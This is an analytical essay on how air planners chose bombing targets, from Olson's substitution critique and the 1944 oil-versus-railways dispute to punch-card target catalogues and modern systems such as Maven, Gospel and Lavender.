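In a 1962 article on target selection in the bomber offensive, the American economist Mancur Olson attributed the disappointing results to substitution, which means replacing a lost good with another or moving what remains from less important uses to essential ones. According to a VoxEU column on his work, Olson found that much of Germany's supply of ball bearings had gone into machines that did not need them. Once designers switched those machines to plain bearings, in which a shaft turns in a simple sleeve, the remaining ball bearings could cover the much smaller range of essential uses. Germany also moved labour and capital from other work to rebuild the lost capacity in safer places. It could draw on stocks, spare capacity and supplies from inessential uses, which delayed the effect of lost production.

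Olson set this against models with fixed proportions. The best known came from the economist Wassily Leontief, who worked for the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. Harrison and Voth see his study of how industries supply one another as the main influence on American target selection. In a Leontief model, each tank takes fixed amounts of bearings, steel and labour. The scarcest input limits output, so losing half the bearings means losing half the tanks, however much steel is left. Olson objected that such a model makes the loss of any "essential" good crippling because it rules out substitution from the start.

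The planners of 1943 were less naive than this suggests, since the Committee of Operations Analysts had asked about substitutes, and the American economists' unit in London followed similar guidelines. But the first item on the committee's list of criteria, quoted in Rinaldi's *Beyond the Industrial Web* (1995), was whether the *product* was indispensable. Olson thought this was the wrong question, because a good may be a necessity in one use and a luxury in another. Aircraft engines may need ball bearings while thousands of other machines do not, and the total number of bearings a country consumes does not show how many are essential.

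His second case was Britain's food supply. Before the war Britain imported more than three quarters of its wheat and flour. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first nine months of the war, and home farming made up only part of the difference. Yet calories per person hardly changed, because people ate less meat and sugar and more bread and potatoes. Poorer countries that grew nearly all their own food sometimes failed to feed their people, since they had fewer luxuries to give up.

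However, substitution used up resources and could reduce output. Germany relocated 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944, which took more than 70 per cent of its available building materials. German sources blamed dispersal for the loss of up to half the potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters between the summer of 1943 and early 1944. Dispersal protected factories from bombs, but scattered plants needed bigger stocks and more trains, which left them more exposed to attacks on the railways.

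### How much one input matters

Economists have since stated the dispute more precisely. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small shock to one industry changes total output in proportion to that industry's sales as a share of national income. If the industry's share is 4 per cent and its productivity falls by 1 per cent, total output falls by 0.04 per cent, wherever the industry sits in the web. Olson argued similarly that, at the margin, a dollar's worth of food has about the same strategic value as a dollar's worth of anything else. Firms buy each input until the last dollar spent on it earns as much as a dollar spent elsewhere, so when supply falls, they first give up the units they value least.

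Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show why Hulten's rule fails for large shocks. In the United States, Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4 per cent of national income. The rule implies that equal shocks to the two would do equal harm, which is implausible when the shocks are large. As electricity runs short, each remaining unit becomes more valuable, so its sales share before the shock no longer measures the damage.

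How fast this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily users replace one input with another. At an elasticity of 1, Hulten's rule holds for shocks of any size. At zero, inputs go together in fixed proportions, as in Leontief's model. Take a country that uses two inputs, one of which accounts for 1 per cent of the total value, and suppose that it cannot make more of either. If x is the fraction of the small input that survives and e is the elasticity, a special case of Baqaee and Farhi's formula gives the fraction of output that survives:

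output = [0.01 × x^((e − 1)/e) + 0.99]^(e/(e − 1))

At an elasticity of 0.2, the exponent on x is −4. Halving the small input makes the bracket 0.01 × 16 + 0.99, or 1.15. Raising that to the power of −1/4 gives an output of 0.966, a loss of 3.4 per cent. If only a tenth of the input survives, the bracket is about 101 and output falls to 0.32. The table gives the percentage of total output lost in each case, using the formula's limits for elasticities of 1 and zero.

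| Loss of the small input | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.4 | 1.0 | 33 |
| Half | 0.7 | 3.4 | 50 |
| Three quarters | 1.4 | 27 | 75 |
| Nine tenths | 2.3 | 68 | 90 |

Nobody knows the true share or elasticity for German bearings, so these numbers illustrate the argument rather than estimate the damage. But they show how Fairchild and Olson could both be partly right. At an elasticity of 0.2, substitution is difficult, but losing a third of the input, roughly what Germany lost in September 1943, reduces output by only 1 per cent, while losing nine tenths is catastrophic. The bombers came closer to that level of loss with synthetic oil, by attacking the plants again after each repair until monthly output had fallen by about 95 per cent. Olson himself cited oil as the case where substitution reached its limit.

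The table assumes that workers and machines cannot move into the damaged industry, but given time they can, so the length of the interruption matters as well as its depth. Baqaee and Farhi also work through the opposite case, in which labour moves freely. Suppose that industries use inputs in fixed proportions and that making bearings takes 1 per cent of a country's labour. If bombing halves what each bearing worker can make and no other workers can move in, total output falls by half. If they can, bearings take up about 2 per cent of the country's labour, and total output falls by only about 1 per cent. Moving people and machines takes months, and after October 1943 Germany had four months without another raid on Schweinfurt.

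The harm also depends on whether bombers hit one firm or a whole industry. Firms within an industry can usually substitute for one another, so losing a single plant tends to do less harm than you would expect from its sales. Different industries are much worse substitutes. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies that put short-run elasticities between inputs well below 1, and sometimes close to zero, which supports the industrial web theory more than Olson's article does. Even so, a partial interruption may do limited harm. They calculate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by only 0.61 per cent, though this is nearly three times the 0.23 per cent that Hulten's rule gives.

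Harrison and Voth's figures for the whole bombing campaign follow a similar curve, though they call their interpretation a conjecture. The light bombing of the early years did not reduce German war production. When the Allies dropped 81,000 tons a quarter on economic targets, production fell short of its potential by 16 index points a quarter. At 285,000 tons, three and a half times as much, the shortfall was 123 points, nearly eight times as large. Part of that increase must have causes other than tonnage, because by the final phase the Allies had shifted much of their effort to transport and German civilians had little left to give up. The figures cover only three phases of one war, which is too few to separate the effects of these causes.

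### Letting software choose the targets

Rinaldi, a US Air Force officer, proposed in 1995 that computers might help planners account for the links between parts of an economy. He complained that planners still split an economy into power, oil, telecommunications and transport, and chose targets in each separately. He wanted to link the programs that engineers already used to simulate such networks. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting them, would then search for the best combination of targets. Much of his data came from interviews with American industrial experts, and he warned against "mirror imaging", the assumption that a foreign economy works like one's own. Simulations of this kind can calculate how power flows through whatever part of a grid survives, but they need further assumptions about what a government will ration, rebuild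 or redesign over the following year.

A more recent proposal would have software learn from data which points are important. C4ISRNET's *The replicator dilemma when mass isnt enough* (2023) is an opinion article by Chance Smith, a US Air Force intelligence officer who had led a targeting unit in the war against Islamic State. Smith recommended graph neural networks, which represent a system as points and links and learn from examples to predict which of them matter, alongside models that estimate a course of action's chance of success. He wanted to hit fewer, better-chosen targets to save munitions and spare buildings that people would need after the war. He conceded that enemy systems are complex, that the American military has struggled to manage its data, and that it is hard to see how such models reach their conclusions.

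Smith pointed out that Netflix and Pinterest use the same techniques to make recommendations. Those companies can make millions of suggestions and see which ones people accept, while analysts of war economies have only a handful of heavily bombed countries to learn from, and their records are hard to interpret. German arms output rose almost in step with Allied bombing until the summer of 1944, so a program trained only on the monthly totals might predict that more bombing would increase production. Harrison argues that isolating the effect of one raid would require a model of how every German industry adjusted to every other. As of 2020, he wrote, "No one has made such a model."

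More detailed records of who buys from whom would not fill this gap. The countries in the table's three columns look identical before the attack, with 1 per cent of value in the small input. Purchase records would show that 1 per cent but not which column applies, and the effect of a large attack depends almost entirely on the column. Baqaee and Farhi likewise write that in real economies sales are easy to observe, but the elasticities that govern large shocks are "not readily observable". Researchers can measure how individual firms substitute, but Baqaee and Farhi call it "hazardous" to work out from that how a whole economy will respond.

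Better data would still help. Some of the committee's errors in 1943 were factual, and a good estimate of German bearing stocks might have corrected them. Past shortages also leave evidence. The aluminium fittings of 1941 were a clue to German engineering, and a country that has lived through sanctions will have left many more such clues. Software that can read parts catalogues and technical drawings could estimate which machines would run on plain bearings, which the committee was badly placed to do because it had no industrial engineer.

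Surveillance might make some predictions unnecessary. Vreeland (2019), in *Targeting the Islamic State*, describes spending months as a Marine targeting officer working out, largely from drone video, which of more than a hundred bunkers in Iraq the group was using. He believed that software that detected activity in the footage would have cut the work to weeks. He did not propose that it decide which targets mattered most. Similar software could show when a damaged factory had started work again, so planners would not have to guess how long repairs would take. This would not have saved the Schweinfurt campaign, because its problem was a shortage of bombers and escorts rather than a lack of information about repairs.

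Some of the missing information may not exist before an attack. Until August 1943 German designers had bearings to spare and little reason to find out how many of their machines could manage without them. The Americans might not have found that number even with every file in Speer's ministry, because the Germans may not have worked it out yet.

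## Oil against railways: how planners compared target systems in 1943 and 1944

Planners could not know in advance how well Germany would adapt to a loss, but they could write down their assumptions and compare target systems on the same terms. A small office of American economists in London tried to do this from 1943. In early 1944 they began a long dispute with Solly Zuckerman, the scientist who had studied the raids on Hull and Birmingham, over whether the bombers should attack oil or railways.

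### The Enemy Objectives Unit

In 1942 Colonel Richard Hughes, the chief American air planner in Europe, had no staff who could analyse intelligence and depended on what the British passed on. He asked for civilians, and the first arrived that September. Their office, the Enemy Objectives Unit (also called the Economic Objectives Unit), formally belonged to the American embassy. Only 15 professionals ever served in it, most of them economists from the Office of Strategic Services. One of the first was Walt Rostow, who later wrote two accounts of the Unit's work and did not claim to be neutral about it.

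Hughes began by asking for aiming-point reports. Rostow's *The Beginnings of Air Targeting* says each report covered one German plant and described its importance to its industry, what each building was for, how fast the plant would recover, and which part the bombers should destroy to cause the largest and longest loss of output. The analysts also visited a British factory that used the same process and asked its manager what damage would disrupt production most. They wrote 285 reports in about eighteen months. Rostow's *Waging Economic Warfare From London* puts all 285 before the end of 1942, which seems too fast for an office that started with two analysts and a secretary.

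British intelligence officers found this interest in single buildings over-optimistic and faintly morbid. Their criticism was reasonable, because the Americans bombed in patterns and the middle of the site was a good enough aiming point for most factories. The reports also did not establish whether a given plant was worth attacking.

An illustrated handbook by a civilian at the Air Ministry answered that question by recommending the largest plants in a variety of industries, without giving a reason. The American air force, still thinking in terms of the industrial web, asked the Unit which industries the whole German economy depended on. The Unit was satisfied with neither approach, and by January 1943 it had agreed its own rules with Hughes. Targets had to serve a stated military aim, tied to the timing of the wider war. Planners had to weigh the damage against what it would take to inflict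 it, after allowing for whatever Germany could divert from civilian use. They had to pick the fewest targets that would achieve the aim, which suited a small bomber force. The bombers had to keep going back until the whole system stayed crippled.

Area bombing failed these tests. The Unit had also read German official papers on Germany's defeat in 1918, which advocates of morale bombing often cited as a precedent. It concluded that Germany had given up because its generals saw they were beaten in the field, and that civilian morale was not decisive.

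### Dating the effect of lost production

In the spring of 1943 the Unit worked out how long a loss of production would take to affect the front. It treated the stock of each weapon as a pool that factories and repair shops filled and losses drained. Dividing the stock by monthly losses, or "wastage", gives the turnover time, which is how long the stock would last if nothing replaced it. The figures were rough, and the analysts had to press reluctant British ministries for them. The last column below is half the turnover time and shows how soon strength would halve if deliveries stopped at once and losses continued at the same rate.

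| Weapon | Front-line strength | Monthly wastage | Turnover time (months) | Months until strength halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 650 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Bombers | 2,400 | 550 | 4 | 2 |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Submarines | 300 | 6 | 50 | 25 |
| Army trucks | 400,000 | 8,000 | 50 | 25 |

An attack on a component takes longer to have an effect. After ball bearing production stops, aircraft makers still have bearings in store, and half-built aircraft already have theirs fitted. The Unit estimated that German fighter strength would take at least five months to halve after all bearing production ended, and tank strength nine months. If we subtract the times in the table, about three and a half months remain for fighters and four for tanks, which is the delay due to bearings already stored or fitted. For trucks the total would be over two years, and the Unit expected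 no decisive effect within any useful period.

When General Arnold asked about timing, the Unit told him to attack bearings as long before the invasion of France as possible. Nine months before June 1944 was September 1943, so the first Schweinfurt raid, in August, came at about the right time. But the estimate assumed that all production would stop, and the raids removed only about a third of Germany's supply. The Unit called its own assumptions optimistic. If bombing only halves fighter deliveries, fighter strength takes three months to halve instead of one and a half, even before allowing for any cushion. The estimate also ignored substitution and the possibility that generals would risk fewer tanks when tanks ran short.

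The Unit's analysis was more useful for ruling targets out. The Casablanca directive had put submarine yards first, but Germany was losing only 6 of its 300 submarines a month, so closing the yards would hardly have shrunk the fleet for years. The Unit recommended sinking more submarines at sea and bombing the factories that made short-lived weapons such as aircraft. On 10 June 1943 a letter from the Chief of the Air Staff redirected the offensive to fighters and ball bearings. The Unit would have preferred to bomb aircraft engine plants rather than airframe plants, because engines seemed more likely to limit German output, but many of the engine plants were around Berlin, which the bombers could not yet reach.

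### Oil, bridges and rail yards

By late February 1944 American escort fighters had beaten the German fighter force over its own bases, and the bombers could take on a larger system. The Unit finished a draft plan against oil on 28 February. It had reviewed ten other target systems and found none as promising. Twenty-three synthetic plants and 31 refineries made over 90 per cent of the Axis supply, and stocks would cover only a few months of operations. A shortage would affect aircraft, tanks and trucks together. But the Unit conceded in the draft that if the bombers destroyed less than half of oil production in the next three months, the loss would not affect the landings or the month after them. Carl Spaatz, who now commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, took up the plan on 5 March.

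Zuckerman had spent 1943 in the Mediterranean, examining bombed sites after the enemy had left. In a 1990 article for The New York Review of Books, he recalled his main finding, that bombing six railway centres between Naples and Palermo had virtually paralysed the network before the Allies landed in Sicily. He now advised Arthur Tedder, deputy to General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander for the invasion of France. According to *Bombing France* (Foucrier, 2020), Zuckerman's plan listed seventy major stations in France and about a dozen targets in Belgium. Such railway centres contain marshalling yards, where crews sort wagons into trains, and the sheds and workshops that keep locomotives running. Tedder called the railways "the one common denominator of the whole enemy war effort". Zuckerman wanted to wear down the whole system, and he expected industry to suffer along with the army.

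The Unit objected that the railways had spare capacity too. According to *Bombing Policy in the Rome and Pre-Normandy Invasion Aerial Campaigns* (Lytton, 1983), British railway experts thought the German army could manage on a fifth of French rail capacity, so bombers would have to remove the other four fifths before military trains stopped. Repair gangs could reopen a single track through a wrecked yard within hours, while a heavy bridge took weeks to rebuild. The Unit proposed cutting the bridges over the Seine and Loire and attacking fuel and ammunition dumps, which would leave enough heavy bombers free to start attacking oil targets.

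Zuckerman's side accepted that a threshold existed. One planning paper, *Air Attacks on Railways* (1944), warned that any "half policy" would have virtually no effect, because results would come only beyond the system's "elastic limit". The two sides disagreed about how much damage it would take to reach that limit. In *Present State of German and French Railway Systems* (1944), Zuckerman used the Ministry of Economic Warfare's damage report to argue that the railways had less spare capacity than the ministry's experts believed.

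The other specialists were divided. Bronowski (1944), in *The Attack on Railways (1)*, judged that wrecking tunnels, bridges and viaducts did the most serious damage and that marshalling yards were poor targets for dislocating a whole railway system. But a Ministry of War Transport paper reached conclusions much like Zuckerman's, according to Vasse (1944), who forwarded it to him with *Letter, G.H. Vasse to SZ*.

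### The meeting of 25 March 1944

Charles Portal, the chief of the British Air Staff, chaired the meeting that was to decide between oil and railways. According to the archive's summary of *Minutes of a meeting held on Saturday March 25th* (1944), the meeting was called to consider Tedder's bombing plan. Eisenhower, Tedder, Harris and Spaatz attended. Eisenhower chose the railways because nobody could guarantee that attacks on oil would weaken the Germans in the west within thirty days of the landing.

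Rostow complains that oil and the French rail yards were "false alternatives", since they served different purposes on different dates. The true rival to the rail-yard plan was the plan to attack bridges and dumps, which the Unit had sent to Spaatz's headquarters on 17 February. Spaatz did not want his staff to promote a separate plan for supporting the armies, so he put forward oil alone. Rostow says that Eisenhower never learned that a complete alternative to the rail-yard plan existed.

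That may go too far. Lytton, drawing on the American official history, reports that Spaatz told Eisenhower on the same day that cutting bridges could seal off Normandy and free bombers for oil. So Eisenhower had heard the idea, but not a detailed plan with targets and tonnages that he could compare with Tedder's. Zuckerman maintained that bridges had been part of the railway plan all along, and that planners delayed attacking them until the last week for security. This is hard to reconcile with a letter of 1 May, quoted by Rostow, in which the air command for the invasion agreed to attack the Seine bridges "only if the effort can be spared". On balance, Rostow seems right that the choice was badly presented. A fairer comparison would have helped the case for bridges more than the case for oil, since the oil draft had already conceded the point about timing.

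Zuckerman suspected that Spaatz cared at least as much about who would command his bombers as about oil. He cited the diary of Ira Eaker, who met Spaatz straight after the meeting and found him "jubilant" over the command arrangements and not very upset about oil. Within a week the dispute had narrowed. In a letter to Eisenhower on 31 March, Spaatz (1944) accepted the attacks on French railways and questioned only whether further effort should go to German railways or German oil.

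Rostow's list of the Unit's criteria does not include civilian deaths, and Zuckerman later admitted that he had become "inured to the idea of casualties". Lindemann, who in 1942 had wanted to make a third of Germany homeless, opposed the railway plan and forecast 80,000 to 160,000 French and Belgian casualties. Zuckerman checked the calculation, found it badly inflated and reduced the forecast to between 8,000 and 16,000. Churchill told Tedder not to exceed 10,000, and in May President Roosevelt declined to restrict the commanders. Foucrier puts the result at 12,000 to 15,000 dead and 20,000 seriously injured. Zuckerman's estimate was much closer than Lindemann's, though far too low if it was meant to include the injured.

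### What the attacks achieved

Advocates of attacking the rail yards had said that a bridge would need 1,200 tons of bombs, while the Unit expected less than a third of that. On 7 May fewer than 50 fighter-bombers attacked six bridges over the Seine. They badly damaged three and dropped a fourth, at Vernon, into the river. By the day of the landings no Seine bridge between Paris and the sea was usable. Lytton divides the tonnage by the targets and gets 765 tons for each rail yard and about 120 for each bridge, so the advocates' figure for bridges was ten times too high. Part of that gap comes from the aircraft, because Zuckerman's figures came from earlier raids in Italy and not from low-flying fighter-bombers. Lytton had argued for bridges himself as an intelligence specialist in Italy, and tons per target do not measure how many trains stopped.

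The effect of bombing the rail yards is harder to judge. French army investigators found that rail traffic had halved by the beginning of June and was down by three quarters in early July. If the German army needed only a fifth of capacity, the half that remained in June was more than enough. But in the northern region traffic fell by 85 per cent, enough to affect military trains, and by then broken bridges were contributing to the fall. The intelligence and supply staffs at Eisenhower's headquarters, SHAEF (1944), concluded with British railway experts that the programme alone would not appreciably delay German reserves in the first four days.

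Foucrier adds reasons to discount the plan's success. Four years of occupation had already run down the network, and a resourceful German quartermaster sent supplies by boat along the Seine. Hitler also kept his best troops near Calais until late July because he expected the main landing there, so they would have stayed away from Normandy even if every train had been running.

Spaatz, meanwhile, found other ways to attack oil. Eisenhower's headquarters had restricted the Mediterranean bombers to marshalling yards but forgot to remove Ploesti, in Romania, from the standard list. Each refinery there had a small yard beside it, and on 5 April the bombers hit the refineries as well as the yards. After Spaatz threatened to resign, Eisenhower let him use two days of clear weather for oil attacks over Germany, and on 12 May his bombers attacked the synthetic oil plants. Decrypted German messages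 showed such alarm that Tedder changed his mind, and in June Eisenhower agreed to a programme that put oil first. Rostow reports that production of aircraft fuel fell from 180,000 tons in March to 10,000 in September, and overall oil supplies from 981,000 tons to 281,000. Germany went on building fighters but lacked the fuel to train pilots and fly them.

Rostow thinks the March decision delayed the oil offensive by nearly two months, but he concedes that nothing known at the time proved that oil would matter by early July. The low point in September fits Eisenhower's reasoning about timing quite well. The rule about persistence also held up. That winter the bombers spent a month helping the armies in the Ardennes, and German oil production recovered significantly, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

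The best evidence for Zuckerman's plan comes from Germany. Harrison and Voth describe how the British survey team compared monthly wagon loadings in 31 railway districts during 1944, of which 23 were heavily bombed and 8 were not. From August, loadings collapsed in the bombed districts but held steady in the others, so general exhaustion cannot explain the collapse. War production fell one or two months after rail shipments did, but the evidence linking the two is weaker because almost everything in Germany, including fuel, was declining in those months. Zuckerman also led the survey, so he was judging his own plan. But Alfred Mierzejewski, a historian with no ties to either side, worked mainly from German records and reached a similar conclusion. More than 90 per cent of Germany's energy supply depended on moving coal, which stopped when the rail yards could no longer function.

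The Unit had rated railways low because it thought the economy could absorb the damage without any loss of fighting power. Olson's argument about substitution would have led to the same rating. His argument held for light attacks, but not for the 113,000 tons of bombs a quarter that the Allies dropped on transport in the last phase. Mierzejewski also thinks that even a complete success against oil would not have crippled German industry, which ran on coal. Attacks on oil did most to ground aircraft and slow armies, while attacks on railways did most to stop factories. The better target depended on which of these effects the Allies wanted, and how soon.

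### Committees and salesmanship

By 1944 Arnold's Committee of Operations Analysts was one of several bodies with a say in these choices. The Jockey Committee, which first met in London in late June 1943, chose only among aircraft and bearing targets. Its members, intelligence officers and representatives of the bomber commands, met weekly for some 93 weeks. They could move a repaired factory back up the list but not reconsider whether fighters were the right target system. Similar committees for oil, tanks and transport followed, and from the autumn of 1944 a Combined Strategic Targets Committee oversaw them.

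In *Selling Schweinfurt* (2020), US Air Force colonel Brian Vlaun argues that such bodies competed for influence in ways that "stimulated quarrels rather than understanding among commanders" (quoted in Air University Press' review of the book). The analysts had to prove their worth, and the air force wanted evidence to win independence from the army. In a second review, Gooderson highlights Vlaun's point that instructors before the war had taught officers to use photographs of bomb damage more to impress outsiders than to learn from them.

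Rostow criticizes his own side for linking fighters to ball bearings. The planners knew that Germany could almost certainly shield fighter production from a shortage of bearings, but "fighters and ball bearings" still became a single phrase inside the air force. He calls this "a tribute to effective salesmanship but not clear thinking".

The Air University Press reviewer finds Vlaun too harsh at times, since the job of intelligence is to take a position and persuade people of it. The 1944 dispute partly supports that view. Zuckerman checked Lindemann's casualty forecast because it threatened his plan, and the Unit challenged the figure of 1,200 tons for the same reason. Both numbers were about ten times too high. The rivalry did more harm by leading people to withhold information. Spaatz held back the bridge plan for reasons of command. Zuckerman, citing Mierzejewski, accused the targets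 committee of suppressing decrypted messages about the German railways, including one from October 1944 which reported that 30 to 50 per cent of works in western Germany had stopped. Zuckerman had an obvious grievance, but his charge is specific and rests on Mierzejewski's research.

### What a ranked list would have to show

Planners in 1944 also made ranked lists. *Selected German Railway Centres* ranks railway targets by priority and groups them by weather zone. A commander could use it to choose between two rail yards on a cloudy day, but not to argue for bombing oil targets instead, because it ranks only railway targets. A program that scores thousands of rail yards or buildings produces a longer list with the same limitation.

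People could argue with a software-generated target list as the Unit and Zuckerman argued only if it included the systems its makers rejected, as the oil draft did with its ten alternatives. The list would also have to state the aim and the date. Bridges rank ahead of oil if the deadline is early July 1944, but oil has a much stronger claim if the deadline is September, and a single score per target hides that reversal. Reviewers would need to be able to see and change the quantities behind the score, such as stocks, wastage, repair times, bombs required and expected civilian deaths. Someone who doubted that a bridge needs 1,200 tons of bombs could then enter 120 and see how the order changes.

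They would also need to know who supplied each number. Vlaun advises commanders to ask which organisational interests are at play, and *Brian D. Vlaun on Lessons Learned for 21st Century Targeting* (Laird, 2021) reports his warning against unrealistic hopes for data analytics. Whoever picks the categories and weights in a program has the influence that the Unit and Zuckerman fought over, and may face less resistance. In 1944 each plan had opponents with their own staff, their own data and a reason to look for mistakes. A list from a single program has no such opponents unless a commander sets up a second team and gives it the same access.

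## How targeting software produces a list

The Enemy Objectives Unit had to gather its facts plant by plant during the war. After 1945, American air planners wanted the facts collected before a war began. The Strategic Bombing Survey had warned that starting another war with so little intelligence "might prove disastrous", and the air force responded by putting the world's potential targets on punched cards, decades before any machine could find a target.

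### The Bombing Encyclopedia

Air intelligence analysts began work on a punch-card file of potential bombing targets in January 1946, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Bombing Encyclopedia of the World* (2012). *The Bombing Encyclopedia of the World* (Collier and Lakoff, 2016) reconstructs the method from lectures by James Lowe, a research director in air intelligence. Analysts plotted each potential target on a map, gave it a number and punched an IBM card for it. The cards recorded how many people a factory employed, what it made and which raw materials it used. A tabulating machine could then pick out every fighter plant near Moscow, for example. Lowe had chosen targets in Japan during the war, and his branch continued to ask the wartime economists' questions about reserves, delays and substitutes.

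Lowe wanted to pass the 70,000 potential targets in a country through a "fine mesh" to find the 70, or the 7, whose loss would do most for the mission. But a machine could sort cards only by the information on them. It could list every aluminium plant above a certain output, for example, but to choose between aluminium and electric power, an analyst still had to judge how the country would manage without one or the other.

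Clinard's *Developments in Air Targeting*, published in a secret intelligence journal, reports that the catalogue had grown from some 2,000 entries to more than 78,000 by 1959. Every entry had a standard form in five parts: codes for the machines, the target's name and location, its category and characteristics, the available maps and photographs, and the sources. A supplementary form listed the estimated output of plants not yet identified, so that analysts could work out each known plant's share of the national total. Clinard warned the people filling in these forms against "a mechanical approach to the information", because they might record each fact correctly but lose their feel for what the facts meant together.

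The codes did not record why a target should be attacked. Henry Nash, one of the analysts who nominated entries, recalled that each one needed a written statement of its strategic importance, in about 50 words or fewer. For larger questions, the air force built separate computer models. Johnson, in a sequel also called *Developments in Air Targeting*, describes one that estimated how planned attacks would affect the Soviet bloc's forces and the economy supporting them. It required figures that analysts had never considered, such as the tonnage of pumps and compressors that a military build-up would use. The data had gaps and the categories were broad, so the model could support only general statements about economic capability. But analysts could rerun it with other figures to see which ones mattered, and one officer used to interrupt arguments by asking critics for a figure of their own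 and offering to use it.

Johnson called the analysis of effects "the mainspring and director of target selection". In the late 1950s, the air force had a catalogue of potential targets and a separate, much weaker tool for judging the effects of destroying them. The catalogue survives as the Basic Encyclopedia, and its numbers still identify fixed targets in American files.

### From sensor data to an approved target

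People had to find the targets for Lowe's cards and fill in every field. Software now does much of that work. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the main software platform of the Pentagon's Maven programme. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the think tank CSIS in about May 2026, draws on public demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the system. The targeting process has seven steps, and each requires input from people.

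1. Collecting data. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Systems of this kind can take in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. People decide which sources to connect and how often to refresh them.

2. Detecting objects. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in an image with a yellow box. They learn from examples that people have labelled, and by December 2017 there were 150,000 hand-labelled images, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. The first detector distinguished people, vehicles and types of building, as Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports. A detector cannot report a kind of object that its labels leave out. Someone must also set a threshold for how confident the model has to be before it marks anything. A low threshold catches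 more real missile launchers, along with more lorries that look like them. These settings need upkeep. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes soldiers who noticed a detector getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

3. Merging records. The software puts reports from different sensors and databases on one map. It needs rules for deciding when two reports concern the same object and which to prefer when they conflict. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. Merging does not correct an old record that nobody has updated, such as the one behind the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

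4. Assigning a class. An object becomes a candidate target once a person or a rule puts it in a class that counts as military, such as an air-defence radar. Staff also keep "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. In public demonstrations of Maven, according to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an operator needs three clicks to turn a point on the map into a formal detection. The entry then moves across the screen through a column for each stage of the process.

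5. Ranking the entries. The order depends on priorities that commanders set. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, set out the American cycle for planning air strikes, which takes 72 hours. The first 12 hours go to objectives and guidance, and staffs then nominate and rank targets to fit them, in recent practice mostly on spreadsheets and slides. The two analysts want software to keep those lists current and consistent. They leave the setting of objectives out of their proposal.

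6. Suggesting weapons. Maven ranks the aircraft or other units that could strike a target by such things as distance, fuel and time to strike. Planners must first specify the effect they want. The right weapon for a building depends on whether they mean to close it for a while, close it for good or destroy what is inside.

7. Asking for approval. A person accepts or rejects the proposal, and the software can then send the target's details and the firing order straight to an artillery unit. The armed forces have to tell the system who holds that authority.

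In public demonstrations, the ranking Maven displays belongs mostly to the sixth step. The officer has already picked a target, and the list compares ways of hitting it.

### Language models in Maven

Maven's detectors are older than today's large language models, which Palantir added as a further layer. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. According to Palantir's documents, users can ask a model about files they have uploaded, set up assistants that draw on their organisation's information, and build small functions without writing code.

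Accounts differ on how close the models come to choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates the other parts of the system and makes them easier to use, but does not recommend targets directly. Artificial Bureaucracy likewise says the models only summarise documents and handle queries. But Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, and that they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. He is describing much more than a search tool, since drafting a course of action means recommending something. Neither he nor Palantir has published evidence of how good the recommendations are.

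Claude's place in Maven became uncertain in 2026. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of the model, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to supply models for classified networks, but at the time of CSIS's writing it was unclear which of them, if any, would run in Maven. Artificial Bureaucracy calls such a replacement "often just a simple configuration change", but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work. A new language model would still use the same detectors, target records and priorities.

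### Gospel

Nobody has demonstrated Israel's systems in public the way Palantir has demonstrated Maven. Outsiders rely on official statements and interviews with unnamed insiders, and the two conflict.

In a public account last updated in October 2026, the Israeli military (IDF, 2024) describes Gospel as a tool that combines data from separate datasets and suggests physical objects that are more likely than others to be linked to an armed group. An analyst must then examine the suggestion independently, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike it. The military's rules prohibit identifying a target solely on the basis of a suggestion from Gospel.

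Northeast Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes an earlier official statement in which the military described automatic tools that "produce targets at a fast pace" and said the goal was "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. According to the newer account, the tools cannot generate targets on their own. Both accounts can be accurate if a person always confirms the result, but a match shows only that the analyst and the program apply the same definition of a target, however loose.

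According to RUSI, a British defence research institute, Israel's targeting directorate works from drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on how people move. +972 Magazine's sources sorted the targets Israel struck into four groups: ordinary military targets (such as rocket launchers), tunnels, "power targets", and the homes of suspected fighters. People presumably gave Gospel categories like these, or examples of them. The sources also said that the army's files include estimates of how many civilians an attack is likely to kill. Other software may plan the strikes. IEMed (2025) describes a system called Fire Factory, in use since 2021, that helps to plan air raids quickly.

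### Lavender

*Lavender*, Abraham's investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reports on a program of the same name. In Fortune's summary (2024), the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts.

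A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit suggests what the characteristics might be. The examples Common Dreams quotes from it are sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. The commander was proposing such a machine, and the book does not establish that Lavender uses the same signs.

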